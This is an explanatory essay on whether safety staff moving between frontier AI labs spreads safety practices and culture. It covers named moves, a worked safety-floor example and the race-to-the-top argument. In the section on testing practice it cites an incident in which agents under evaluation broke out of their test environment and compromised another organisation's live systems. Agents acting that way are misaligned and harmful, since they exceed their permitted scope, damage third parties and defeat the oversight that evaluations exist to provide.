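# Staff moves between AI labs and the spread of safety practices and safety culture

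## What safety staff can carry from one lab to another

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them employ safety researchers. Some work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities or draft the rules on when a model is fit for release. When safety researchers change jobs, they often move to a competitor, and people who follow AI disagree about how these moves affect safety across the industry. Some expect careful habits to spread with the people who hold them. Others think careful people are gathering at one company and leaving the rest worse off. A third group would prefer that they work outside the companies, in independent bodies.

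In May 2024 Jan Leike, the head of alignment at OpenAI, resigned and publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Later that month he joined Anthropic, a rival lab, in a role that Lazzaro called almost identical to his old one (*AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, 2024).

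Anthropic could have gained three things from hiring Leike: methods, testing practice and norms. He knew ways to train and supervise models so that they behave as intended. He knew which tests to run before a release and how to read the results. He also had a sense of when a lab should delay and when an employee should object. A rival could have learned some of this without hiring anyone, but how much differs considerably among the three.

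### Methods

Leike's research plan was public before he moved to Anthropic, so anyone there could have already learned it. He had explained it at length ten months earlier on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The plan was to build a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

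Tacit knowledge is know-how that people struggle to write down. They learn it by working alongside experts in person, not by listening to them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a study of how such skill passes from experts to novices, adds that written instructions are never complete, so readers need some tacit knowledge just to follow them.

The sociologist Harry Collins told Physics Today about scientists who tried to build a certain kind of laser from written articles alone. Their devices looked like lasers but would not lase. People who had visited a working lab knew to build a metal frame that held a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People with only a circuit diagram, which does not show the length of a wire, put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy. The connecting lead was then too long, and its inductance (its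 opposition to changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a later case in which Western scientists took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge. Collins stressed how much depended on scientists meeting in person.

Small implementation details also matter in AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a rating model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. OpenAI published the method, yet outsiders had trouble reproducing its results. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) attributes this partly to subtle details that can make training unstable, and lists more than 20 that mattered in rebuilding one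 early OpenAI experiment on summarising text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical problem of this kind. If the model's answers are regularly cut off, the rating model has to score text unlike anything it was trained on, and its scores become unpredictable.

In 2022, someone who knew these details had knowledge that a rival lab could not look up. The rival can now find much of it in a paper and a textbook, though according to the textbook, popular open tools still differ widely in how they implement the method. A new hire's knowledge of methods therefore mostly gives the lab a head start, which lasts until somebody publishes the details.

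### Testing practice

Labs publish a fair amount about their dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Many also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which test results require which safeguards. A newcomer can copy all of this quickly.

Knowing which results to distrust is harder to copy. If a new model does badly on a test of hacking skill, it may be unable to hack, or the testers may have given it too little time, given it the wrong tools, or phrased the task in a way that made it refuse. Someone who has run the test on several earlier models has a sense of which explanation is likely and knows what to rerun before anyone reports a reassuring number. Anthropic, writing about its use of AI systems to repair alignment failures, warned that evaluations such as Petri, one of its tests for misaligned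 behaviour, are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark for them exists. The published caveat is useful, but readers still have to work out which score is misleading on which model.

Copying another lab's tests may even do harm if the staff who use them don't also learn to distrust a passing result. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that labs treat a passed benchmark as evidence of safety, and then treat an uneventful release as proof that both the model and the benchmark were sound. According to the paper, an organisation can complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster. It cites an incident in July 2026, documented by OpenAI, in which agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and compromised another organisation's live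 systems. Its broader case rests on three historical disasters (the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX), which it offers as evidence of how drift works, not of how often it ends badly. Still, if the paper is even partly right, a lab gains more from hiring an experienced tester than from downloading the same tests.

### Norms about delay and objection

Norms are the hardest of the three to find in writing, though some are written down. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI providers calls for companies to foster a healthy risk culture, for example by regularly reminding staff about whistleblower protection and allowing them to challenge decisions internally. The companies' own documents cover risk culture in less detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*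 (2025) scored 12 companies, and 8 of them got 10% or less on risk culture. Scores for encouraging staff to speak up varied widely.

A sentence such as "staff may challenge decisions" leaves out most of what a person needs to know, including how bad a result must look before a release slips by a week, who raises it and with whom, and, most importantly, who has to prove what. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that rubber seals in the rocket boosters would fail. According to Barkett and colleagues, years of schedule pressure had by then reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers who urged caution had to show that a flight was unsafe, instead of having to show that it was safe before it could go ahead. The Thiokol engineers could not prove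 that the launch was unsafe, so it went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.

A researcher who comes from a lab where those who want to release a model have to show that it is safe will expect the same at the next lab, and will notice when it is missing. Colleagues there may come to share that expectation, or may gradually weaken it.

### Safety culture

Norms of this kind, once a whole organisation shares them, are usually called safety culture. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident, and people in the nuclear industry then used it for five years without agreeing on what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at nuclear plants receive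 "the attention warranted by their significance".

Under that definition, only a good culture counts as a safety culture. For AI labs, a neutral definition is more useful because it allows a safety culture to be strong or weak. In this sense, a lab's safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed or profit.

In the 1991 report, the advisory group also held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically; the work also takes alertness, judgement and a sense of accountability. The group divided safety culture into a framework, for which management is responsible, and the attitude of staff at every level as they work within it. The framework consists of clear lines of authority, adequate resources, and a stated policy that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary. A safety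 researcher can bring an attitude to a new employer, but the framework depends on that employer's management.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey to object to engineers who treat culture as an operating system that an organisation can install. In their view, a culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power, so nobody can transfer one piece of it and expect the same effect elsewhere. For example, an airline's culture may allow a junior pilot to override a senior one, but the override holds only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. They make a similar point about appointed critics, who may provide only the appearance of scrutiny if they lack independence, information or influence. Experiments on team decisions have found that a devil's advocate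 has limited effect when the others see the dissent as a formality.

Their evidence comes mostly from accidents in other industries, and they grant that some kinds of team training do make organisations substantially safer. The warning therefore leaves open that a hire could shift a lab's culture, but it is a reason not to assume that a new hire has brought a culture with them. When Leike left OpenAI, he told its staff that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, as if it were a product. But he was talking to people already inside, who could change the culture by changing what they did at work and who had a standing there that a newcomer lacks at first.

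### The safety floor

Even if a lab gains from a hire, the hire may not raise the industry's safety floor, which is the level of safety practice at the least careful frontier lab. That floor matters most, and it can stay the same or fall while the industry average rises.

Take three invented labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and score the safety practice of each from 0 to 10.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Average | Floor |
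|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Alder staff join Birch | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Cedar staff join Alder | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Alder staff join Cedar | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 |

If some of Alder's staff join Birch and teach it everything they know, while Alder keeps its routines, the average rises by one point, but Cedar remains as careless as before. The last two rows have the same average, but the lowest score has halved in one and doubled in the other.

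Safety standards at the least careful lab deserve separate attention because a single lab can cause a severe accident. If the yearly chance of such an accident is 1% at Alder, 3% at Birch and 10% at Cedar, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90), or about 13.6%. Halving the risk at Alder lowers the total to 13.1%, while halving it at Cedar lowers it to 8.8%. These numbers are made up, and the least careful lab is not always the most dangerous, because real labs also differ in how capable their models are and how many people use them. But if risks are anywhere near this uneven, most of the possible reduction would come from the riskiest labs.

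It is hard to tell how weak risk culture actually is at the weakest labs, because the low marks are based on published frameworks and a lab may behave better or worse than its documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors check not only whether policies exist but also whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults before they cause incidents.

### What a mover may take

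Roughly, the law lets people take their skills to a new employer but not their old employer's documents. In the United States, the federal provision on trade-secret lawsuits, *Civil proceedings* in the U.S. Code, lets a court forbid the misuse of a secret but not bar someone from taking a job. Any conditions the court sets on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows". Similarly, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) gives employers no ground for limiting the use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in the normal course of a job.

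"Documents" here includes trade secrets that staff remember. The directive protects the use of skills and of information that is not a trade secret, so someone who changes labs and repeats a secret training recipe from memory cannot rely on it for protection.

Labs can lawfully hire people for what they learned at a previous employer, though taking that employer's files can be unlawful. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached staff and encouraged them to steal confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026, holding that questions about a candidate's past projects are a routine part of hiring. xAI's separate suit against the engineer at the centre of the dispute, who denies wrongdoing, was still active at the time, according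 to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

None of these rules separates safety skill from other kinds. An engineer who can keep RLHF training stable can use that skill to make a model better behaved, or to make it more useful and easier to sell. Capability leakage happens when staff take knowledge that makes models more powerful to a rival. Economists have long studied the general process as "learning by hiring", and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that are rich in it. That research is about technology, so it is stronger evidence for the spread of capability knowledge than for the spread of careful habits.

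The dispute over staff moves is therefore about whether the safety floor rises when safety researchers change labs, and whether any safety they add outweighs the capability leakage that comes with them. A yes to one question does not settle the other. For example, a few good hires might raise Cedar's safety score from 2 to 4 but also help it build, a year early, a model for which 4 is not enough.

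## Who has moved, 2020 to 2026

Most safety researchers publicly known to have moved between frontier labs left OpenAI, and most of those went to Anthropic. A few moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, and a few others left Google DeepMind or joined Meta. Hardly anyone is publicly known to have left a safety job at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind for xAI, Microsoft or a Chinese lab.

The table below lists the best-documented moves in order of date.

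| Date | Who | From | To | Field or role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic | Founders |
| 2021 | Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI | Alignment |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alignment |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alignment |
| February 2025 | John Schulman | Anthropic | Thinking Machines | Later chief scientist |
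| March 2025 | Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Attacks on AI models |
| July 2025 | Summer Yue | Scale AI | Meta | Alignment and risk |
| January 2026 | Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alignment |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI | Head of preparedness |
| June 2026 | Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo | Virtue AI | Meta | AI security |

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

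Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other researchers left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they worried that it was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). Dario founded Anthropic the following year.

It is hard to say how many of the founders count as safety staff. Rogelberg calls Dario OpenAI's former vice president of research, while The Decoder calls him its head of safety and says Daniela led safety and policy there from May to December 2020. Dario had led safety work before he was promoted to run research more broadly. Tom Brown, who left with them, had led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. So the people who took OpenAI's safety ideas to Anthropic also knew how to build OpenAI's models.

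Leike made the next well-known move, from OpenAI to Anthropic, in May 2024. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* quotes his plans to work on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge), weak-to-strong generalisation (using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) and automated alignment research, which was the core of his plan at OpenAI.

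John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him in August. The Decoder reported that Schulman had been at OpenAI for nearly nine years and had led post-training for the model behind ChatGPT. Post-training turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Schulman had also been due to take over Leike's old position.

Unlike Leike, Schulman made no public complaint. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied that he was leaving because OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. He wrote that its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* that he left Anthropic after only five months to join the startup, now called Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman could not establish why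 he left so soon. Five months gave him little time to change how Anthropic worked, but probably enough to learn a good deal that was useful to his next employer.

Andrea Vallone moved to Anthropic in January 2026 after three years at OpenAI. She had built OpenAI's "model policy" research team and helped develop training processes for rule-based rewards, a technique that scores a model's answers against written rules. In her last year there, she led research on how a chatbot should respond when a user shows signs of emotional over-reliance or mental distress. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026) quotes a post in which she said this question had "almost no established precedents". If she was right, few people outside OpenAI could have had comparable experience. She joined Anthropic's alignment team, under Leike, to continue her research.

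Earlier hires seem to have helped attract later ones. Schulman said he wanted to do research "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics" that interested him most, and Leike was already at Anthropic when Schulman and Vallone arrived. This kind of sorting can happen even when nobody is unhappy with the lab they are leaving. These moves show that Anthropic attracted people who already cared about alignment, but not whether those people changed anything once they arrived.

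### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until that April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The people Kokotajlo counted worked on how to keep such systems from causing a catastrophe.

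Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier, and both of his figures are approximate. They exclude staff who work on the safety of OpenAI's current models, and it is unclear whether the 16 include anyone hired during the year. Kokotajlo also said that after OpenAI dissolved the group Leike had co-led, some of those who remained moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. In the reply Goldman quotes, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no other number.

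Goldman names ten of the people who left. The most useful source on where they went is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A GitHub user saved a copy of the public list on 28 July, when it showed 1,134 signatories and their employers (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

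Four of the ten appear on that list as Anthropic employees: Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov. Markov had worked at Anthropic since at least April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on a court declaration in which he criticised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Schulman appears as chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

Collin Burns also worked at Anthropic, but had left by April 2026. That month, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the US Commerce Department had chosen Burns to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then picked someone else during his onboarding.

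Jonathan Uesato probably went to Anthropic too. The reference list of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) credits Uesato, Leike, Schulman and others with a 2025 paper called *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) attributes a work of that title to Anthropic's alignment research team. Outsiders sometimes write papers with Anthropic's staff, so this doesn't prove that he worked there.

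Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded his own lab, Safe Superintelligence (Fortune, 2024). It is hard to establish from public sources where Jeffrey Wu and Yuri Burda went next. Wu was one of 12 former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that some of the 12 now worked at Anthropic, but did not name them (NBC San Diego).

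At least six of the ten, and probably seven, worked at Anthropic at some point. Only one, Sutskever, definitely went elsewhere first. If Kokotajlo's count includes all ten, and OpenAI hired no replacements, about four more people left whom Goldman does not name. In that case, anywhere from 6 to 13 of the roughly 14 people who left could have gone to Anthropic. Anthropic was clearly the main destination among the people we can trace. It is likely that most of OpenAI's departing AGI safety staff went there, but this is still a guess.

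Their reasons for leaving are even less certain than where they went. Kokotajlo had the impression that people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He suspected that those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and unprepared for the consequences, but he could not speak for all of them. Schulman's statement is a reason not to assume that everyone on the list left in protest.

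William Saunders, a former OpenAI colleague of Kokotajlo's who is not among Goldman's ten, also appears on the 2026 list as an Anthropic employee. He and Kokotajlo wrote a letter in August 2024 criticising OpenAI's opposition to a California AI safety bill.

### Moves into OpenAI

Dylan Scandinaro is the clearest case of a senior safety hire moving the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI made him head of preparedness, its term for work on severe risks from its models. He came from an AGI safety role at Anthropic, according to The Verge's *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". In a post, Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time for the work. He didn't publicly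 criticise Anthropic.

If a single hire can bring one lab's safety practices to another, a head of preparedness, the job Scandinaro took at OpenAI, is the kind of hire most likely to do it. A researcher who joins an existing team can argue for better tests, but a head of preparedness is much more likely to get the company to run them. When OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, at $555,000 a year plus equity, Altman said it involved work on cyberattacks, the release of biological capabilities and the safety of systems that can improve themselves. The previous head, Aleksander Madry, had moved in 2024 to a job on AI reasoning in which safety was only a related part. Altman also said he planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the whole company.

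OpenAI had also recruited from DeepMind. Leike moved in 2021, shortly after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and went on to lead OpenAI's alignment work. Mia Glaese appears to have made the same move later. DeepMind's 2022 paper on Sparrow, an experimental chatbot trained to follow a set of rules, lists Amelia Glaese as first author.

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese and promoted her to vice president of research and safety. She was already its vice president of research and head of alignment, according to WIRED. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation. If Glaese did come from DeepMind, two of the people who have led alignment at OpenAI gained some of their experience there, and neither had recently joined OpenAI when it gave them the most responsibility.

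Some of OpenAI's other recruits had little to do with safety. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired three top executives from Thinking Machines in January 2026, the month Vallone's move became public. A simple count of people joining OpenAI from rivals would not distinguish these hires from Scandinaro.

### Google DeepMind, Thinking Machines and Meta

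Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. He works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make AI systems fail or reveal what they should not. He wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become so much harder over several years that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. *5th March 2025* (Willison, 2025) links this difficulty to DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI research group. Labs that block papers can lose the researchers who write them to competitors, who then gain through hiring the knowledge they might otherwise have gained from the papers.

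Thinking Machines has hired at least two former leaders of OpenAI's safety work. Besides Schulman, it hired Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Schulman had also spent five months at Anthropic, so Thinking Machines could learn about both larger labs from him.

Most of Meta's known safety recruits came from outside the other frontier labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 top researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the company built up its superintelligence group in mid-2025, but that was a general drive to hire people who could build powerful models. Summer Yue, who joined in July 2025 to work on safety and alignment, came from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just invested heavily. According to a profile on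 IQ.wiki, she had founded a lab at Scale that tested AI models, and had earlier worked on language models at Google. By July 2026 she was Meta's director of alignment and risk.

In June 2026 Meta also hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the security startup Virtue AI, along with some of their staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) described the hires as an effort to strengthen the security of AI agents. Other Meta employees on the July list have titles in alignment, preparedness or frontier risk evaluation. So Meta has safety staff, but few are publicly known to have come from a safety team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Yue comes closest to a direct link, but she worked at Scale between Google and Meta.

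### xAI, Microsoft and Chinese labs

There is almost nothing to report for these companies. The *Pacing the Frontier* list provides a rough check. Of the 1,134 signatories that akrolsmir recorded, 1,116 work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Several of the other 18 work at Thinking Machines or at small startups, and one named signatory works at Microsoft, with no job title given.

This is weak evidence that safety researchers avoid these companies. The statement was addressed to the US government, so employees of Chinese labs had little reason to sign it, and staff elsewhere may not have signed because their employers disapproved. A mid-level safety researcher could also join xAI or a Chinese lab without any English-language news outlet reporting it.

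Still, the gap matters for the safety floor. If the least careful frontier lab is one of these companies, the known moves have mostly bypassed it. Any improvement there would have to come through published work, regulation, customer pressure or unreported moves.

### How good the data are

None of these sources is a complete count of safety staff. Kokotajlo counted one group at one company from what he and his contacts knew. The *Pacing the Frontier* list includes only people who agreed with the statement and chose to sign it. Anthropic's 533 signatories make up 47% of the list, which may reflect the statement's popularity there more than the number of safety researchers Anthropic employs. The list also gives only current employers, so identifying a move requires another source for where the person worked before. It also goes out of date quickly. Jacob Coxon, listed at Anthropic, resigned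 in September after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Investors have better data on movement, but it covers engineers in general rather than safety researchers specifically. Fortune (2025) drew on a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire about engineers leaving OpenAI and Google DeepMind for Anthropic. The named safety researchers moved in the same direction, which is some reason to think the pattern is real. But the match also suggests that safety may be only part of the explanation. Fortune lists other attractions, including autonomy for researchers, flexible working, clear career paths and the popularity of Anthropic's models with software developers. If engineers of every kind are moving to Anthropic, some safety researchers would probably have moved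 there even if its approach to safety were no different from OpenAI's.

Press coverage favours famous people. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* leads with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later worked at Tesla, and gives his position at Anthropic as "unknown". A researcher who runs tests every day, like Steven Bills, is unlikely to appear in such an article but may bring more usable knowledge than a famous executive. Reporters also have a better story when someone leaves OpenAI with a warning about safety than when someone quietly joins it. The named moves in this chronology include at least eight safety researchers who went from OpenAI to Anthropic after its founding and only one who went the other way, but the true ratio is probably less lopsided.

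Job titles aren't enough to decide who counts as safety staff. On the July 2026 list, Kirchner, Bills, Markov and Vallone are all "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic. So is Nicholas Joseph, who explains in a comment that he leads pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. A count based on titles alone would put him, the head of Anthropic's most important capability work, in the same category as its alignment researchers. Schulman is hard to classify even with a full biography, because he led the post-training that made ChatGPT useful and then moved to Anthropic to work on alignment.

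Counts of moves between labs also miss people who leave the labs altogether. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent evaluator (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). A better record would show who worked on safety at each lab each year, what they did, where they had worked before and where they went next. The labs hold most of that information in their personnel files.

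## The view that moves raise standards across the industry

Some people expect movement between labs to make the whole industry more careful, including the labs that researchers leave. They think this happens in three ways. The first is transfer, where a newcomer brings a safety practice that the receiving lab lacked. The second is competition for staff, where labs improve their safety work because their researchers could leave for a more careful rival. This can happen even if nobody moves. The third is presence, where a few committed people inside a careless lab do far more good than none.

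The best-known defenders of the first two ideas have a stake in Anthropic. Dario Amodei runs the company, and Holden Karnofsky works there on preparing for the risks of advanced AI and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky acknowledged both ties in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, and advised listeners not to take his views on trust. Buck Shlegeris, who argues for presence, works at Redwood Research, a separate AI safety group.

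### Transfer

Karnofsky is most excited about taking an idea that might reduce risk, finding the many ways it breaks, and fixing them until it is cheap enough for a competitive company to use. Other labs are then more likely to adopt it, which he calls exporting.

One example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to jailbreak a model, meaning to trick it into giving help it should refuse. Karnofsky describes how much work they took beyond the research. Staff had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep their running costs low, and update the filters and those systems together. They also had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and get partners who offer Anthropic's models on other platforms to follow the same basic rules.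 Much of this depended on busy people in other departments who had their own priorities. A rival could learn how the filters work from a paper, but someone who had spent a year deciding on exemptions would know which ones cause trouble.

Those who defend exporting safety practices to other labs don't rely mainly on hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of other companies adopting safety methods once Anthropic has published them. Staff moves matter only if they spread something that publication doesn't. If they do, a lab that hires someone who ran a practice elsewhere should adopt it sooner than similar labs that only read the paper, and its version should include details that the source lab hasn't published. For example, OpenAI's preparedness work should have grown more like Anthropic's since Dylan Scandinaro arrived in February 2026, in ways that Anthropic's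 public documents can't explain, though only someone who has seen both labs from the inside could check this.

One objection is that labs copy practices that make money. Karnofsky notes that RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, have spread throughout the industry. Some critics take this as a sign that the techniques are really commercial improvements, and he doesn't try to settle the matter.

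His broader answer is that cheap, partial measures are still worth having. He compares them to campaigns for farm animals that he helped fund when he led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Activists asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, and by his rough estimate at least half the pledges were kept. But he says this worked only because the measures were cheap for the companies. The comparison gives little reason to expect a lab to copy an expensive practice, such as holding back a finished model for several months.

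### Competition for staff

Amodei calls his version of the second mechanism the "race to the top". In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he defined it as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example.

In Amodei's account, the process starts when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, X, that its rivals lack, and some researchers choose Anthropic because of it. When they accept, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. If they adopt it, Anthropic loses its hiring advantage and has to find something new.

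Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, led one of the company's first teams in this work, though it had no commercial use for three or four years. The work attracted recruits, and Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that other labs soon formed interpretability teams. He thought some of those labs found the research inspiring, while others were afraid of looking less responsible.

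His other example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. He said it had a lot in common with constitutional AI and that Anthropic could learn from the parts that were new. Fridman believed that John Schulman, who had joined Anthropic by then, had worked on the spec. Anthropic could therefore have learned from it by reading it, by competing with OpenAI, or by hiring Schulman, and these mechanisms are hard to separate in practice.

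The threat of leaving can protect safety standards even when nobody leaves. Suppose Cedar, the careless lab in the earlier invented example, could save $10 million by dropping a round of safety tests, but three researchers would then leave, and replacing each would cost $5 million. Cedar keeps the tests and nobody moves. If Cedar doesn't mind losing the researchers, or they have nowhere better to go, it drops the tests. A count of moves would therefore miss the cases in which the threat worked best.

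If Amodei is right, we should also see labs improve a practice after losing candidates over it, whether or not they hire anyone who has used it. Labs that recruit from the same pool should become more alike, and labs that recruit elsewhere should lag behind. The improvements also have to be real. Karnofsky remarked that companies already compete for talent by claiming to care about safety, and a lab worried only about its image can make that claim without changing its practices.

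### Whether Anthropic overstates the race to the top

The evidence for the hiring effect is mostly Amodei's word. He does not say how many candidates passed on his message or how many practices spread as a result, and rivals have not published what candidates told them. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture to work there, so they may cite a practice because it is the right thing to say, which gives rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. He grants that the effects are usually good. A false impression can still lead a lab to adopt a useful practice, but the lab may drop it once it notices that few researchers cared.

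Amodei has exaggerated at least one success, the speed with which other companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. In CFR's 2025 talk *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that within a few months of Anthropic's first framework "the other companies all followed suit". When Anthropic (2026) announced the framework's third version, it named only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having moved that quickly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since September 2023. None of this shows that they did so because of competition for staff.

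Anthropic also conceded that parts of its plan had not worked. It had hoped its framework would help create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous, but its tests were too ambiguous for that. It added that a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes that such frameworks were never meant to make careful labs slow down while others press on. The *Pacing the Frontier* petition describes intense competitive pressure on every company not to slow down alone. The race to the top may therefore spread practices that a lab can adopt while keeping pace with its rivals, but it probably won't lead labs to slow down.

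One company's example can also lower standards. The third version of Anthropic's policy replaced some firm commitments with public goals, and GovAI worries that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

Some critics object to the whole race-to-the-top strategy. Amodei admits that it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then drawing its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard he considers far too low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

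In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called on governments to make other frontier labs do the same. His call on governments suggests that he doesn't expect Anthropic's example and competition for staff to be enough to make every rival follow.

### Labs that don't compete for these researchers

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, brought up xAI. An update had led its model, Grok, to identify itself as Hitler and make antisemitic remarks. Despite wide press coverage, xAI was still operating and apparently still hiring. Karnofsky answered that even xAI has a safety framework and takes some precautions, though it may care less than other companies. But the case suggests that a lab faces little pressure from its staff if they don't mind such incidents.

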